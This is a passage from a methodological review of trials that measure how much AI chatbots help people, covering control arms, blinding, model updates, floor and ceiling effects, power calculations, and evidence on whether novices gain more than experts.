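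Asking people how much AI helps them avoids the need for a control arm. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents reported a median 3x increase in their speed and a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work. METR gives tentative reasons for doubting figures this large, but the first trial provides a stronger one. Developers in that trial who had just spent weeks using AI thought it had saved them time, when it had actually slowed them down.

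Giving the control group an older model is more promising, since nobody has to give up AI. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the gain from a better model, but not how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

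Companies could also study a new tool as they introduce it. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often cannot give a tool to everyone at once. Those still waiting for it can then serve as the control arm. This works if practical matters such as server capacity decide who gets the tool first, but not if the keenest staff get it first.

### What blinding can and cannot fix

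Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations of AI can change how they work, which researchers call expectancy effects. Someone who expects a chatbot to do the job may try less hard, or may persist longer because success seems possible.

Expectations can even make performance worse. The developers in METR's study expected AI to save time, but it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues list this optimism among the likely causes, since it may have led the developers to use AI on tasks they could have done faster without it.

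Whether an expectancy effect is a bias depends on the question. Researchers comparing what two models can do would want to remove it, but those predicting what will happen when a company gives its staff a chatbot should leave it in, because real employees have expectations too. Expectations change with the news and with experience, though, so a result that depends on them may not last.

Blinding the graders protects the scoring from bias, but it doesn't correct for differences in participants' effort or for bias in outcomes they report themselves. METR's developers reported their own working times and knew when they had used AI. If their beliefs about AI biased those reports, the bias probably made AI look faster, so it is unlikely to explain the slowdown.

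Using an older model as the control makes some blinding possible, because both arms have a chatbot and the researchers can conceal which model each person has. Experienced users may still guess which one they have from the quality of the answers.

### When the model changes halfway through

A company can alter a chatbot without changing its name. One interviewee noticed during planning for a cyber study that a model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. The risk is greatest for studies that last months.

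An update does not necessarily bias the comparison. Suppose that in the first month of a two-month spreadsheet trial, 50% of people succeed with the chatbot and 35% with web search. The company then improves the chatbot, and the search engine starts to show AI summaries. In the second month the rates are 70% and 45%, so the uplift rises from 15 percentage points to 25.

If half of each arm takes part in each month, the overall rates are 60% and 40%. The 20-point difference is a fair estimate of the average uplift over the two months, although the trial no longer measures the effect of one fixed chatbot.

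Now suppose 80% of the chatbot users take part in the second month and 80% of the control participants in the first. The overall rates become 66% and 37%, and the measured uplift is 29 points, more than the true uplift in either month. This happens because the arms now differ in when they took part as well as in whether they had the chatbot. Staggered scheduling, which some interviewees recommend for preventing spillover, carries this risk.

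AI companies sometimes give an update to some users before others. Paskov and colleagues see this as a threat to internal validity, because participants in the same arm then receive different treatments. Comparing the whole arm with the control arm can still give a valid average effect for that mix of versions, though nobody could recreate the mix later. Comparing users of the two versions is riskier because, if paying customers get the update first, they may differ from the rest in skill or motivation.

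The interviewees want companies to guarantee researchers a fixed version of the model for the length of a study and to label every change to the model and its settings. Even if companies do this, the model may no longer be available when the results appear. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that a trial can take two years or more from planning to final results.

### Reporting three scores together

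Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that every study of harmful uplift should include at least three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. "Alone" for people still includes web search and other ordinary tools, because taking those away would make the AI look more useful than it is. From the three scores they calculate two ratios:

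uplift ratio = people with AI ÷ people alone

synergy ratio = people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone.

A synergy ratio above 1 means people and the AI did better together than either did alone. A comparison of two invented chatbots shows what the third score adds.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Uplift ratio | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 35% | 30% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
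| Second chatbot | 35% | 75% | 60% | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The two chatbots give the same uplift, so a study that reported only uplift would miss the difference between them. With the first, people and the chatbot make up for each other's weaknesses. People using the second do worse than the chatbot alone, as physicians did with GPT-4. Uplift from the second could therefore rise simply because users learn to rely on the chatbot more or switch to an agent that does the work.

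The synergy ratio is a poor measure of danger, however, because a novice who merely passes on a model's answer has still gained an ability she lacked. The AI-alone score also depends on how well the researchers prompt the model, and there is no such score for physical tasks like cell culture, which a chatbot can't do alone.

The uplift ratio depends heavily on how many people succeed without AI, which makes one of its proposed uses risky. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the ratio becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without AI, and they would treat this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But if 5% of people can do a task unaided, a control arm of 20 will contain no successes 36% of the time, so an infinite ratio could simply result from a small control arm. They also suggest planning studies to detect an uplift ratio of 5 or more, but the ratio can't reach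 5 when over 20% of the control arm succeeds. Reporting the three scores with their intervals avoids both problems.

The comparison can use completion times instead of success rates. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on rerunning the code behind published research to see whether it gives the same results. The best agent solved all 39 benchmark tasks alone, so adding a person could not have raised its score. In a small randomised study with 20 other papers, they measured time, and people working with an agent took less than half as long as people without one. The true saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished. Timing the agent alone on the same papers would show whether the people sped it up or slowed it down.

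Vaccaro and colleagues also want to use past studies to predict the uplift from new models. They would fit a regression, a statistical formula that relates the uplift in those studies to the models' benchmark scores, and run new trials mainly as spot checks or when the predicted uplift was high. This would require many past studies with the same task and the same control arm, and few exist. It would also require benchmarks that predict what people achieve with a model, and exam scores largely failed to do so in Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice.

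## How do very hard and very easy tasks distort the result?

Even with a good control arm, a trial can miss uplift because its task is too hard or too easy. If almost everyone fails with or without AI, researchers have too few successes to compare (a floor effect). If almost everyone succeeds without AI, there is little room to improve (a ceiling effect).

Suppose 95% of the control arm repairs the household-budget spreadsheet. Even if everyone with the chatbot succeeds, the gain is 5 percentage points and the risk ratio is 100 ÷ 95, or about 1.05. The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the control arm's success rate. A reader who sees 1.05 may conclude that the chatbot hardly helps, even though it prevented every failure.

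When a task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds, the risk ratio can be very large, but it depends on a handful of people. If 1 of 100 people succeeds without the chatbot and 4 of 100 succeed with it, the risk ratio is 4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 35. One more success in the control group would reduce the ratio to 2, and one fewer would make it infinite.

Tasks of medium difficulty are usually the most informative. In the table, the chatbot doubles the odds of success at every level of difficulty. The last column gives the number of people a trial needs in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

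| Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in points | Risk ratio | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 1.98 | 2,400 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 1.90 | 510 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 | 1.67 | 170 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.33 | 130 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 1.11 | 260 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 1.03 | 960 |

The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total, too few to detect this effect reliably at any difficulty.

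### What the laboratory trial planned for

The tasks in Active Site's trial with 153 novices were hard enough to produce a floor effect, even though Hong and colleagues had used pilot simulations to estimate how many people would succeed at each core task.

| Task | Without AI, planned | Without AI, observed | With AI, planned | With AI, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
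| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the three planned success rates without AI gives 13%, but the researchers used 18.8% because they assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would also be more likely to produce the virus. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, they needed about 75 people per arm with a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have needed about 92.

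Outside forecasters were less optimistic. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They predicted that 12% of participants would complete all three tasks without AI and 27% with it. At those rates, the trial would have had about 75% power and would have needed nearly 120 people per arm to reach 90%.

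The planning figure for cell culture without AI was almost exactly right, although Hong and colleagues write that success in cell culture was much higher than they had anticipated. The planning figures for cloning and virus production had large errors. The researchers had also expected AI to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, but the opposite happened.

Errors like these multiply when the primary outcome requires success at several tasks. If researchers overestimate the success rate at each of three independent tasks by a third, their estimate of the success rate for all three will be about 2.4 times the true rate.

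Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes in the control arm, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. The planned success rates correspond to AI multiplying the odds by about 2.9. Even if AI had helped that much, the difficulty of the tasks would have cut the trial's power from 90% to about 70%.

Five people in the control arm completed all three tasks, so the AI arm would have needed 13 successes, a risk ratio of about 2.6, for a statistically significant result. If AI really doubled the success rate, the trial would probably have missed it, and any significant result would have overstated the effect, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

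### What the null result rules out

The interval for the primary outcome runs from 9.9 points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher, so the result is compatible with both harm and a substantial benefit. But the planned gain of 21.6 points and the forecast gain of 15 points are both very unlikely.

The relative effect is much less certain. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both the 2.15 implied by the plan and the 2.25 implied by the forecast. The trial therefore contradicts the predictions about how many more people would succeed with AI, but not the prediction that AI would roughly double the success rate.

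Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is right for the number of additional successes under the trial's conditions, but doubling a 6.6% success rate adds only about 7 successes per 100 people, while doubling a 30% rate would add 30. People with more time or better equipment might start from a higher rate, and the trial cannot rule out a large gain for them.

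The forecasters may also have been right about novices without AI. Five of those 76 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of 3% to 14%, and the forecast was 12%. With AI, four of 77 people succeeded, which is compatible with a rate of 2% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high.

### When people manage without AI

In the same trial, the pipetting warm-up was easier. 78% of the control arm succeeded, so even a 100% success rate with AI would have given a risk ratio of only 1.29. The two arms succeeded at similar rates, but the median time to success was about two days with AI and three without it (P = 0.016, one-sided). The median number of attempts was 5 with AI and 8 without it.

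Time to completion is a useful outcome near the ceiling because people who all succeed can still differ in speed. However, the result can depend on how the data are analyzed. When the researchers compared average times, with non-finishers included, AI saved an estimated 3.3 days at pipetting, with an interval from 10.2 days saved to 3.7 days lost. Measuring time helps little near the floor, where few people finish. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, and the groups' average times to do so differed by 0.1 days over a 53-day period. Speed may also matter less than success to someone with months to spare.

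The small study at Los Alamos had a different version of the ceiling problem. Three of the five people without ChatGPT finished within two attempts, some with help from staff. Even if all five people with ChatGPT had finished, chance alone would produce a gap that large 44% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task had low "resolution" and recommended tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete.

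That advice works only if people with AI can complete the task. If all five people with AI succeed and all five without it fail, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even in such a small study (P = 0.008). But a task too hard for the control arm may also be too hard for people with AI, as the harder challenges were in the RAND cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest making an easy task harder, for example by limiting the time or mislabelling some samples. This lowers the control arm's success rate, but the trial then partly measures how well AI helps people overcome an artificial obstacle.

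AI can create a ceiling effect when both arms have it. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gave all participants the AI assistant Copilot and trained groups differently in how to use it. On one writing task, 68.1% of documents received the maximum score, so the scores could not measure any further improvement in those documents from the training. Trials that compare a new model with an older one are especially likely to have this problem.

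Researchers can guard against both extremes by including tasks that range from easy to hard. RAND used three chains of tasks, and the easiest gave some information about uplift when the others gave almost none. But each additional task takes up participants' time, and testing several outcomes raises the chance of a false positive.

The grading can also go out of date quickly. When Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to AI agents in 2026, the agents solved each one in under an hour. The researchers now want practice systems with active defenders, who can detect and counter an attack. These are more realistic and probably harder, but also more complex and expensive to build, and their difficulty depends on the defenders' skill.

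### Getting more from a hard task

The most direct way to avoid a badly chosen task is to run a pilot. Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to try the full procedure on people outside the main study and check for floor and ceiling effects. The pilot needs to be fairly large. If 4 of 10 people succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%, but if 16 of 40 succeed, the range narrows to between 26% and 55%.

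Hong and colleagues report that the laboratory work was considerably harder for novices than their pilot testing and expert advisers had suggested. They recommend larger pilots or longer trials. Both take time, and the models may change in the meantime. A full pilot of an eight-week trial would delay the results by at least two months.

Researchers can sometimes adjust for a task that proves too hard after a trial has started. At first, novices had to pipette accurately before they could attempt the other tasks. So few succeeded that on the second day the researchers doubled the error they would accept for moving on. They also let anyone who had not met this looser standard by the tenth day proceed to cell culture and cloning. They did not change the definition of success at pipetting. Without these changes, the pipetting warm-up could have kept many novices from attempting the core tasks.

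A milestone gives credit for partial progress, but one that comes late in a task can be almost as hard to reach as the end. In the laboratory trial, only 13% of each arm reached the milestone for virus production. An earlier milestone would have separated people who made a good start from those who made none, but reaching it would have been weaker evidence that they could finish.

An ordinal score instead records the furthest step each person reached, so it uses information from everyone. But the model Hong and colleagues used estimates a single odds ratio for each task, which adds the assumption that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step of the task by the same amount.

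Suppose 50 of 100 people without the chatbot find at least one error in the spreadsheet, and 10 of them repair every error. With the chatbot, 80 of 100 find at least one error and 10 repair every error. The chatbot multiplied the odds of finding an error by 4 but didn't change the odds of repairing them all. A single odds ratio for both steps would fall between 1 and 4, wrongly implying that the chatbot helped people repair every error.

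Pooling results from several tasks, as Hong and colleagues did with their Bayesian model, also makes an estimate more precise. On a log scale, the model's interval for the three core tasks is about half as wide as the interval from the raw counts, which would normally require about four times as many participants. But if AI helps with cell culture and not with cloning, pooling can make the estimate for cloning too optimistic. The model is also weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

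### Why a head start may not matter

AI can help with individual steps, as it seemed to in the laboratory trial, without leading more people to finish.

Suppose 50 of 100 people get past the first step of a long task without AI, and 90 of 100 do so with it. If a tenth of the people who pass the first step finish the task, AI raises the completion rate from 5% to 9%. But the additional 40 people may be less skilled than the other 50. If all 40 fail at a later step, the completion rate stays at 5%. A trial with about 77 people per arm could not reliably tell these two cases apart, because the expected number of completions with AI would be about seven in the first case and four in the second.

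AI may also help with steps that were never the main obstacle. If almost everyone fails at the last step and AI does not help with it, making the earlier steps easier will produce few additional successes. Participants can also start quickly but in the wrong direction, as with the AI arm's early requests for cloning materials.

Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible for someone who can keep trying for months, but an eight-week trial cannot test it. Step-by-step records are good evidence of where AI helps, but researchers still have to count completions to find out whether AI enables more people to do the whole task.

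### How strong should the evidence be?

Kelly and colleagues propose a P value cut-off of 0.005 for new claims, which would make all these problems worse. With 75 people per arm and the success rates Hong and colleagues planned for, a two-sided test at that cut-off would have had only about 54% power. Kelly and colleagues would allow a less strict cut-off for direct replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group, but very few uplift studies are that large.

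Whether to use the stricter cut-off depends on how often AI has a real effect and which mistake does more harm. Suppose researchers test 100 chatbots on the spreadsheet task, with 290 people per arm in each trial. Thirty of the chatbots raise the success rate from 20% to 30%, and the other 70 have no effect.

- With a cut-off of 0.05, the trials miss 6 of the 30 real effects and produce three or four false positives.
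- With a cut-off of 0.005, they miss 15 real effects and will probably produce no false positives.

The stricter cut-off avoids about three false positives but misses nine more real effects, so it is better only if a false positive does at least about three times as much harm as a missed effect. If only 5 of the 100 chatbots had a real effect, it would avoid about four false positives and miss one or two more real effects. It would then be better unless a missed effect did at least about three times as much harm as a false positive.

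In safety work, missing a real effect will often do more harm than reporting a false one. A company that misses an effect may release a dangerous model without enough protection. A false positive may delay a useful model or lead the company to add unnecessary safeguards. Kelly and colleagues warn that underestimating AI can lead to complacency and too little investment in safety, but their cut-off reduces the risk of false positives by making missed effects more likely.

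The usual cut-off of 0.05 does not solve the problem either, because failing to find an effect does not show that the model is safe. Kelly and colleagues recommend considering an equivalence test when researchers expect little or no effect. In this test, researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. For safety, they may need to rule out only a large increase, just as the Swedish breast-screening trial tested only whether AI made screening much worse. If 20% of people succeed without AI and the model has no effect, a trial needs about 200 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 10 percentage points, and about 790 per arm to rule out a gain of 5.

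Floor effects can make such a test too easy to pass. If all 153 people in the laboratory trial had failed, the interval for the difference would have run from about −5 to 5 percentage points. That result would have ruled out a 10-point gain on that task but provided almost no evidence about how much AI helps on tasks that some people can complete.

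## Do novices gain more than experts?

A task can be too hard for a beginner and easy for a professional, so averaging their results can hide differences in how much AI helps each group. Many people expect AI to help beginners most because it offers knowledge that professionals already have. Several studies support this, but which group gains more can depend on how researchers measure the gain.

Suppose 5% of novices repair the household-budget spreadsheet without AI and 15% with it, while experts go from 60% to 75%.

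| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3 | 3.4 | 11% |
| Experts | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 1.25 | 2 | 38% |

Novices gain more as measured by the risk ratio or the odds ratio, but experts gain more as measured by the difference in success rates, and AI also prevents a larger share of their failures. A company that wants more correct budgets should multiply the difference for each group by the number of staff in it. With 900 novices and 100 experts, AI would add 90 correct budgets among the novices and 15 among the experts, even though experts benefit more on average.

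The choice of scale also affects statistical tests. Logistic regression normally compares odds ratios and linear regression compares differences, so they can give different answers about which group AI helped more. The claim that novices gain more is safest when it holds on every scale, as it does when only novices improve. Even then, a ceiling effect may have hidden the experts' gain.

### When luck looks like levelling up

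Researchers often sort people into weak and strong groups by how they performed before getting AI. Any such score is partly luck. Suppose scores on a spreadsheet test average 50 out of 100, and half the variation between people comes from lasting skill and half from luck on the day. A person's expected score on a second, similar test is then

50 + 0.5 × (first score − 50).

Suppose that, without help, people who scored 30 on a first test average 40 on a second, and people who scored 70 average 60. If everyone takes the second test with a useless chatbot, the weak group will seem to gain 10 points and the strong group to lose 10. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

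A control arm solves the problem if researchers compare people who had the same first score. Control participants who scored 30 will also average 40 the second time, so the measured effect of the useless chatbot is zero. The problem returns if researchers use the same scores to sort people and as the baseline for their gains.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, showed how large this error can be. They studied 140 radiologists who judged how likely various findings were on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. When they measured a radiologist's unaided error and gain from AI on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring about 0.3 points of benefit (P < 0.001). When they measured unaided error on one set of cases and the gain on another, a method called split sampling, the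 relationship was no longer statistically significant.

### Comparing two gains

The difference between novices' and experts' gains is called an interaction, and it is much harder to measure than the average gain. If a trial has equal numbers of novices and experts, the estimate of each group's gain uses only half the participants, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines the errors in both. The difference therefore has twice the margin of error of the average gain. Detecting a difference as large as the average gain takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many.

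A trial needs about 580 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average rise from 20% to 30%. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between novices' and experts' gains, it would need roughly 2,300 people if novices gained 15 points and experts 5, and over 9,000 if the gains were 12.5 and 7.5. RAND's cyber trial had 157 people, far too few for such a comparison.

Researchers with small samples often test each group separately and report that AI significantly helped novices but not experts. That does not show that novices gained more. Suppose novices gain 10 points and experts 6, each with a standard error of 4. The novices' gain is significant (P = 0.01) and the experts' is not (P = 0.13), but the 4-point difference between them could easily be chance (P = 0.48).

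### Where weaker performers gained most

The best-known evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. A tool built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Access to the tool raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average.

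The weakest fifth of agents, ranked by earlier performance, resolved 36% more issues per hour, an increase of about 0.5 issues. The productivity of the strongest fifth did not change significantly, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Weaker agents therefore gained more both in absolute terms and as a percentage.

The company introduced the tool gradually, and managers chose who got it and when, so the study was not a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in performance among agents who got the tool with changes among agents who did not yet have it. The average results were similar when they allowed for managers' choices.

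They also checked for regression to the mean by plotting productivity for weak, middling and strong agents. It rose in all three groups, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But if the tool helped everyone, luck could still have exaggerated the weak agents' gain and hidden some of the strong agents'. The results by length of service are more convincing, because luck doesn't affect how long someone has been in a job. With earlier performance held constant, agents with less than a month's service gained 0.7 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year's gained nothing.

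A randomised trial at the online retailer Alibaba had a similar but more extreme result. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 customer-service agents, about half of whom got an assistant that drafted the opening of each chat. Access raised customer ratings by an average of only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings. It lowered ratings by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest earlier ratings.

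Regression to the mean may account for part of that contrast. Agents received about 65 ratings each in four weeks, and chance alone would typically move an average of 65 ratings by about 0.2 points. The researchers used the earlier ratings both to sort the agents and as the baseline for measuring change. In their basic model, they assume that without the tool, ratings would have followed the same daily pattern for everyone. If they also assumed this in the analysis by skill, they would have counted some changes due to chance as effects of AI.

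There is also evidence that the top agents' decline was real. Ni and colleagues report that sorting agents by other measures, such as speed, gives similar results. Customers of the top agents were also slightly more likely to return with the same problem within three days.

The study of security analysts most often cited as evidence of a narrowing gap is much smaller. *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper by Basque, Doria and colleagues from the 2026 NDSS security conference, studied 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each person examined two practice programs, using language-model features in their software for one of them, chosen at random. Two researchers scored their written explanations from 0 to 8, and the main measure was points per minute.

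Novices' rate rose by about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, while experts' rate barely changed. But the paper elsewhere gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, and a rise from 0.06 to 0.07 would be less than 40%. Points per minute is also an awkward measure because it ranks someone who earns 2 points in 10 minutes above someone who earns all 8 in an hour.

Basque and colleagues found a significant gain for novices (P = 0.03) and a non-significant one for experts. They tested the two groups separately, so these results do not establish that novices gained more. They describe novices with a model as matching experts because the two groups' rates did not differ significantly. With 24 people in each group, however, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so experts may still have been well ahead.

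### A trial designed to compare the gains

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered trial of 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, in two education groups. The trial was large enough to test directly whether AI assistance affects the two groups differently. Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss, analysed several sources of information, and wrote a reply explaining a business problem and proposing a solution. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

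The more educated group outscored the less educated group by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, a difference of 0.41. If scores vary by about one standard deviation within each group, a trial of this size has a margin of error of about 0.23 for that difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Regression to the mean is not a concern either, because the researchers grouped people by education rather than by an earlier test score.

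This is the strongest evidence here that AI can narrow a gap between groups, but the groups differed in education, which is not the same as expertise. The researchers deliberately chose a task that needed no specialist knowledge, so the result may not carry over to tasks where novices don't know what to look for.

### Where experience made no difference, or helped

Yu and colleagues found that radiologists varied widely in how much they benefited from AI. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict the benefit, either separately or together. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally still more accurate with it.

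A moderate effect of experience remains possible. The researchers used all three characteristics to predict who would benefit more. The two groups' average gains were almost identical, but the difference between them had a margin of error of roughly 0.45 points, about half the gap between the radiologists who gained most and those who gained least. All the participants were radiologists, so the study included no real beginners.

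Reviews of other kinds of medical imaging are inconclusive. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer*, which covers three-dimensional breast scans, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* reports that junior doctors with AI did worse than senior doctors with AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. That comparison doesn't show which group gained more, because juniors could have improved more than seniors and still done worse overall.

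In some studies, stronger users gained more. Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment by Otis and colleagues that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business assistant. The assistant had no significant average effect on revenues and profits, but entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained and those doing badly lost. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because it would make the weaker group appear to gain. Cruces and colleagues also cite Roldan's (2024) study of a university debating competition, in which more able participants gained more. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) found productivity gains mainly among experienced developers.

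### Who counts as a novice?

Some of the disagreement arises because studies use "novice" and "expert" for very different people.

| Study | Less skilled group | More skilled group |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Weakest fifth on speed, resolutions and customer satisfaction | Strongest fifth on the same measures |
| Ni and colleagues | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth, all with under a year's service |
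| Basque and colleagues | Self-described novices, averaging two years' experience | Self-described experts, averaging six years |
| Yu and colleagues | Radiologists with six years' experience or less | Radiologists with more than six years |
| Cruces and colleagues | People with less than half of a postsecondary degree | People with more than half of one |

A finding that "experts gain little" in one of these studies is weak evidence about experts in another, because the studies draw the line between novice and expert in different places. At Alibaba, someone with a few months' experience could be a top performer, while the average "novice" reverse engineer had two years' experience. The software developers in METR's study had worked on their own projects for an average of five years, so they were more specialised than most of the experts in the table.

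The labels also mix up experience, skill and education. A radiologist can have 20 years' experience and below-average accuracy. When people label themselves, they also compare themselves with those around them. Basque and colleagues checked their labels against performance without a model, and the experts scored higher on average (4.8 out of 8, against 3.1). This confirms that the groups differed, but not that either would count as novices or experts elsewhere.

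Studies would be easier to compare if they reported each group's unaided score on the task itself. Dividing people into more than two groups also helps, because the benefit may not rise or fall steadily with skill. At Alibaba, access to the assistant shortened the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 7% in the lowest-rated fifth, 11% to 12% in the next two fifths, 7% in the fourth and 4% in the highest. Comparing only the lowest and highest fifths would have missed the larger gains in the second and third.

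### Why the same tool can favour either group

AI helps beginners most when it supplies something they lack and experts already have. The developer of the customer-support tool gave extra weight to top agents' chats when training it, so its suggestions reflected those agents' methods. The suggestions showed weaker agents approaches they had not been using, but mostly repeated what the best agents already did.

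Novices' larger gains can disappear if a user needs knowledge to get good help. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 90% of questions about a routine spreadsheet, whoever asks, and everyone follows its answers. Novices who succeed 20% of the time alone gain 70 percentage points, and experts who succeed 85% of the time alone gain 5. On a harder spreadsheet, novices succeed 5% of the time alone and experts 40%. The chatbot's accuracy now depends on how well the user describes the problem, so it answers 25% of the novices' questions correctly and 75% of the experts'. Novices then gain 20 points and experts 35.

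The Argentine trial provides some evidence of this. Chat records show that the more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better, which may be why they stayed slightly ahead. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) calls this skill "AI Interaction Competence" and argues that it determines who benefits. It reports that training and guidance on working with AI reduced the variation in people's results without lowering the average. However, the reverse engineers who had used language models more often did not benefit more from them.

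Experts often fail to reject wrong answers, though they should be better at it than novices. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggled to tell accurate AI estimates from inaccurate ones. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the correct probability, it reduced the radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points. When it was wrong by more than 80 points, it increased their error by about 17 points, although this happened in only 371 judgments.

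Checking AI's answers takes time, so using AI can slow down someone who is already fast. Suppose getting and checking an answer takes 7 minutes, the answer is right 60% of the time, and otherwise the user does the task herself. An expert who needs 10 minutes alone will average 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 11 minutes with AI. A novice who needs 40 minutes alone will average 7 + 0.4 × 40 = 23 minutes with AI, if she can check the answer as quickly and as well as the expert. If she can't, she will take longer or accept wrong answers.

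Checking suggestions does not seem to explain the top agents' decline at Alibaba. They took about 6.4 seconds to accept or reject a suggestion, slightly less than the lowest-rated agents, and they used fewer suggestions. The researchers instead think the assistant disrupted how top agents juggled several chats at once. Using the assistant appeared to increase the time these agents spent away from each customer, but the evidence is weak (P < 0.1 for the overall increase).

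AI can also change which work is left for people. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a field experiment with 40 sales agents in which a chatbot filtered out uninterested customers. Less skilled agents became slower because the remaining cases were harder, while skilled agents kept up or got faster. With only 40 agents, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the explanation is plausible.

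### Doing better with AI and learning from it

A novice who matches an expert while using AI may not have acquired the expert's skill. Wang and Baiocchi call what she has learned the skilling effect, and researchers can measure it only by testing her without AI.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group data science tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Most of the consultants had no coding experience. The treatment group received ChatGPT and a short training session on using it, and the control group received training on Stack Overflow and other public resources. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks.

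The researchers used the average score of professional data scientists working without AI as the benchmark. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. Those who already had some coding skill did as well as the data scientists on coding and statistics, but not on prediction.

Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the treatment group did better than the control group on technical questions answered afterwards without ChatGPT. They compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. The treatment group was also worse than the control group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, so using it had not taught them when to trust it.

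The size of the gains is less certain than it looks, because ChatGPT may have affected who finished, which would bias the comparison. The trial involved 986 consultants and the abstract gives a sample of 573, but only 487 submitted work on the tasks. The consultants also took the follow-up test after at most a few hours of practice, so it cannot show what they would learn from months of use.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found much the same with the board game Othello. In their main comparison, 111 people played an endgame with an AI coach, and a control group of 100 played it without one. Both groups then played two similar endgames alone. The coached group finished the first game with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the control group. In the later games, the coached group was ahead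 by only 0.25 discs (95% interval −0.6 to 1.1), so it kept at most about a fifth of its original advantage. Its players still rated their own success in the later games higher than the control group did.

Players who often explained their own thinking to the coach did better alone, while those who often asked for the best move did better with the coach and worse without it. Players who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages outperformed the control group by 1.8 discs in the later games.

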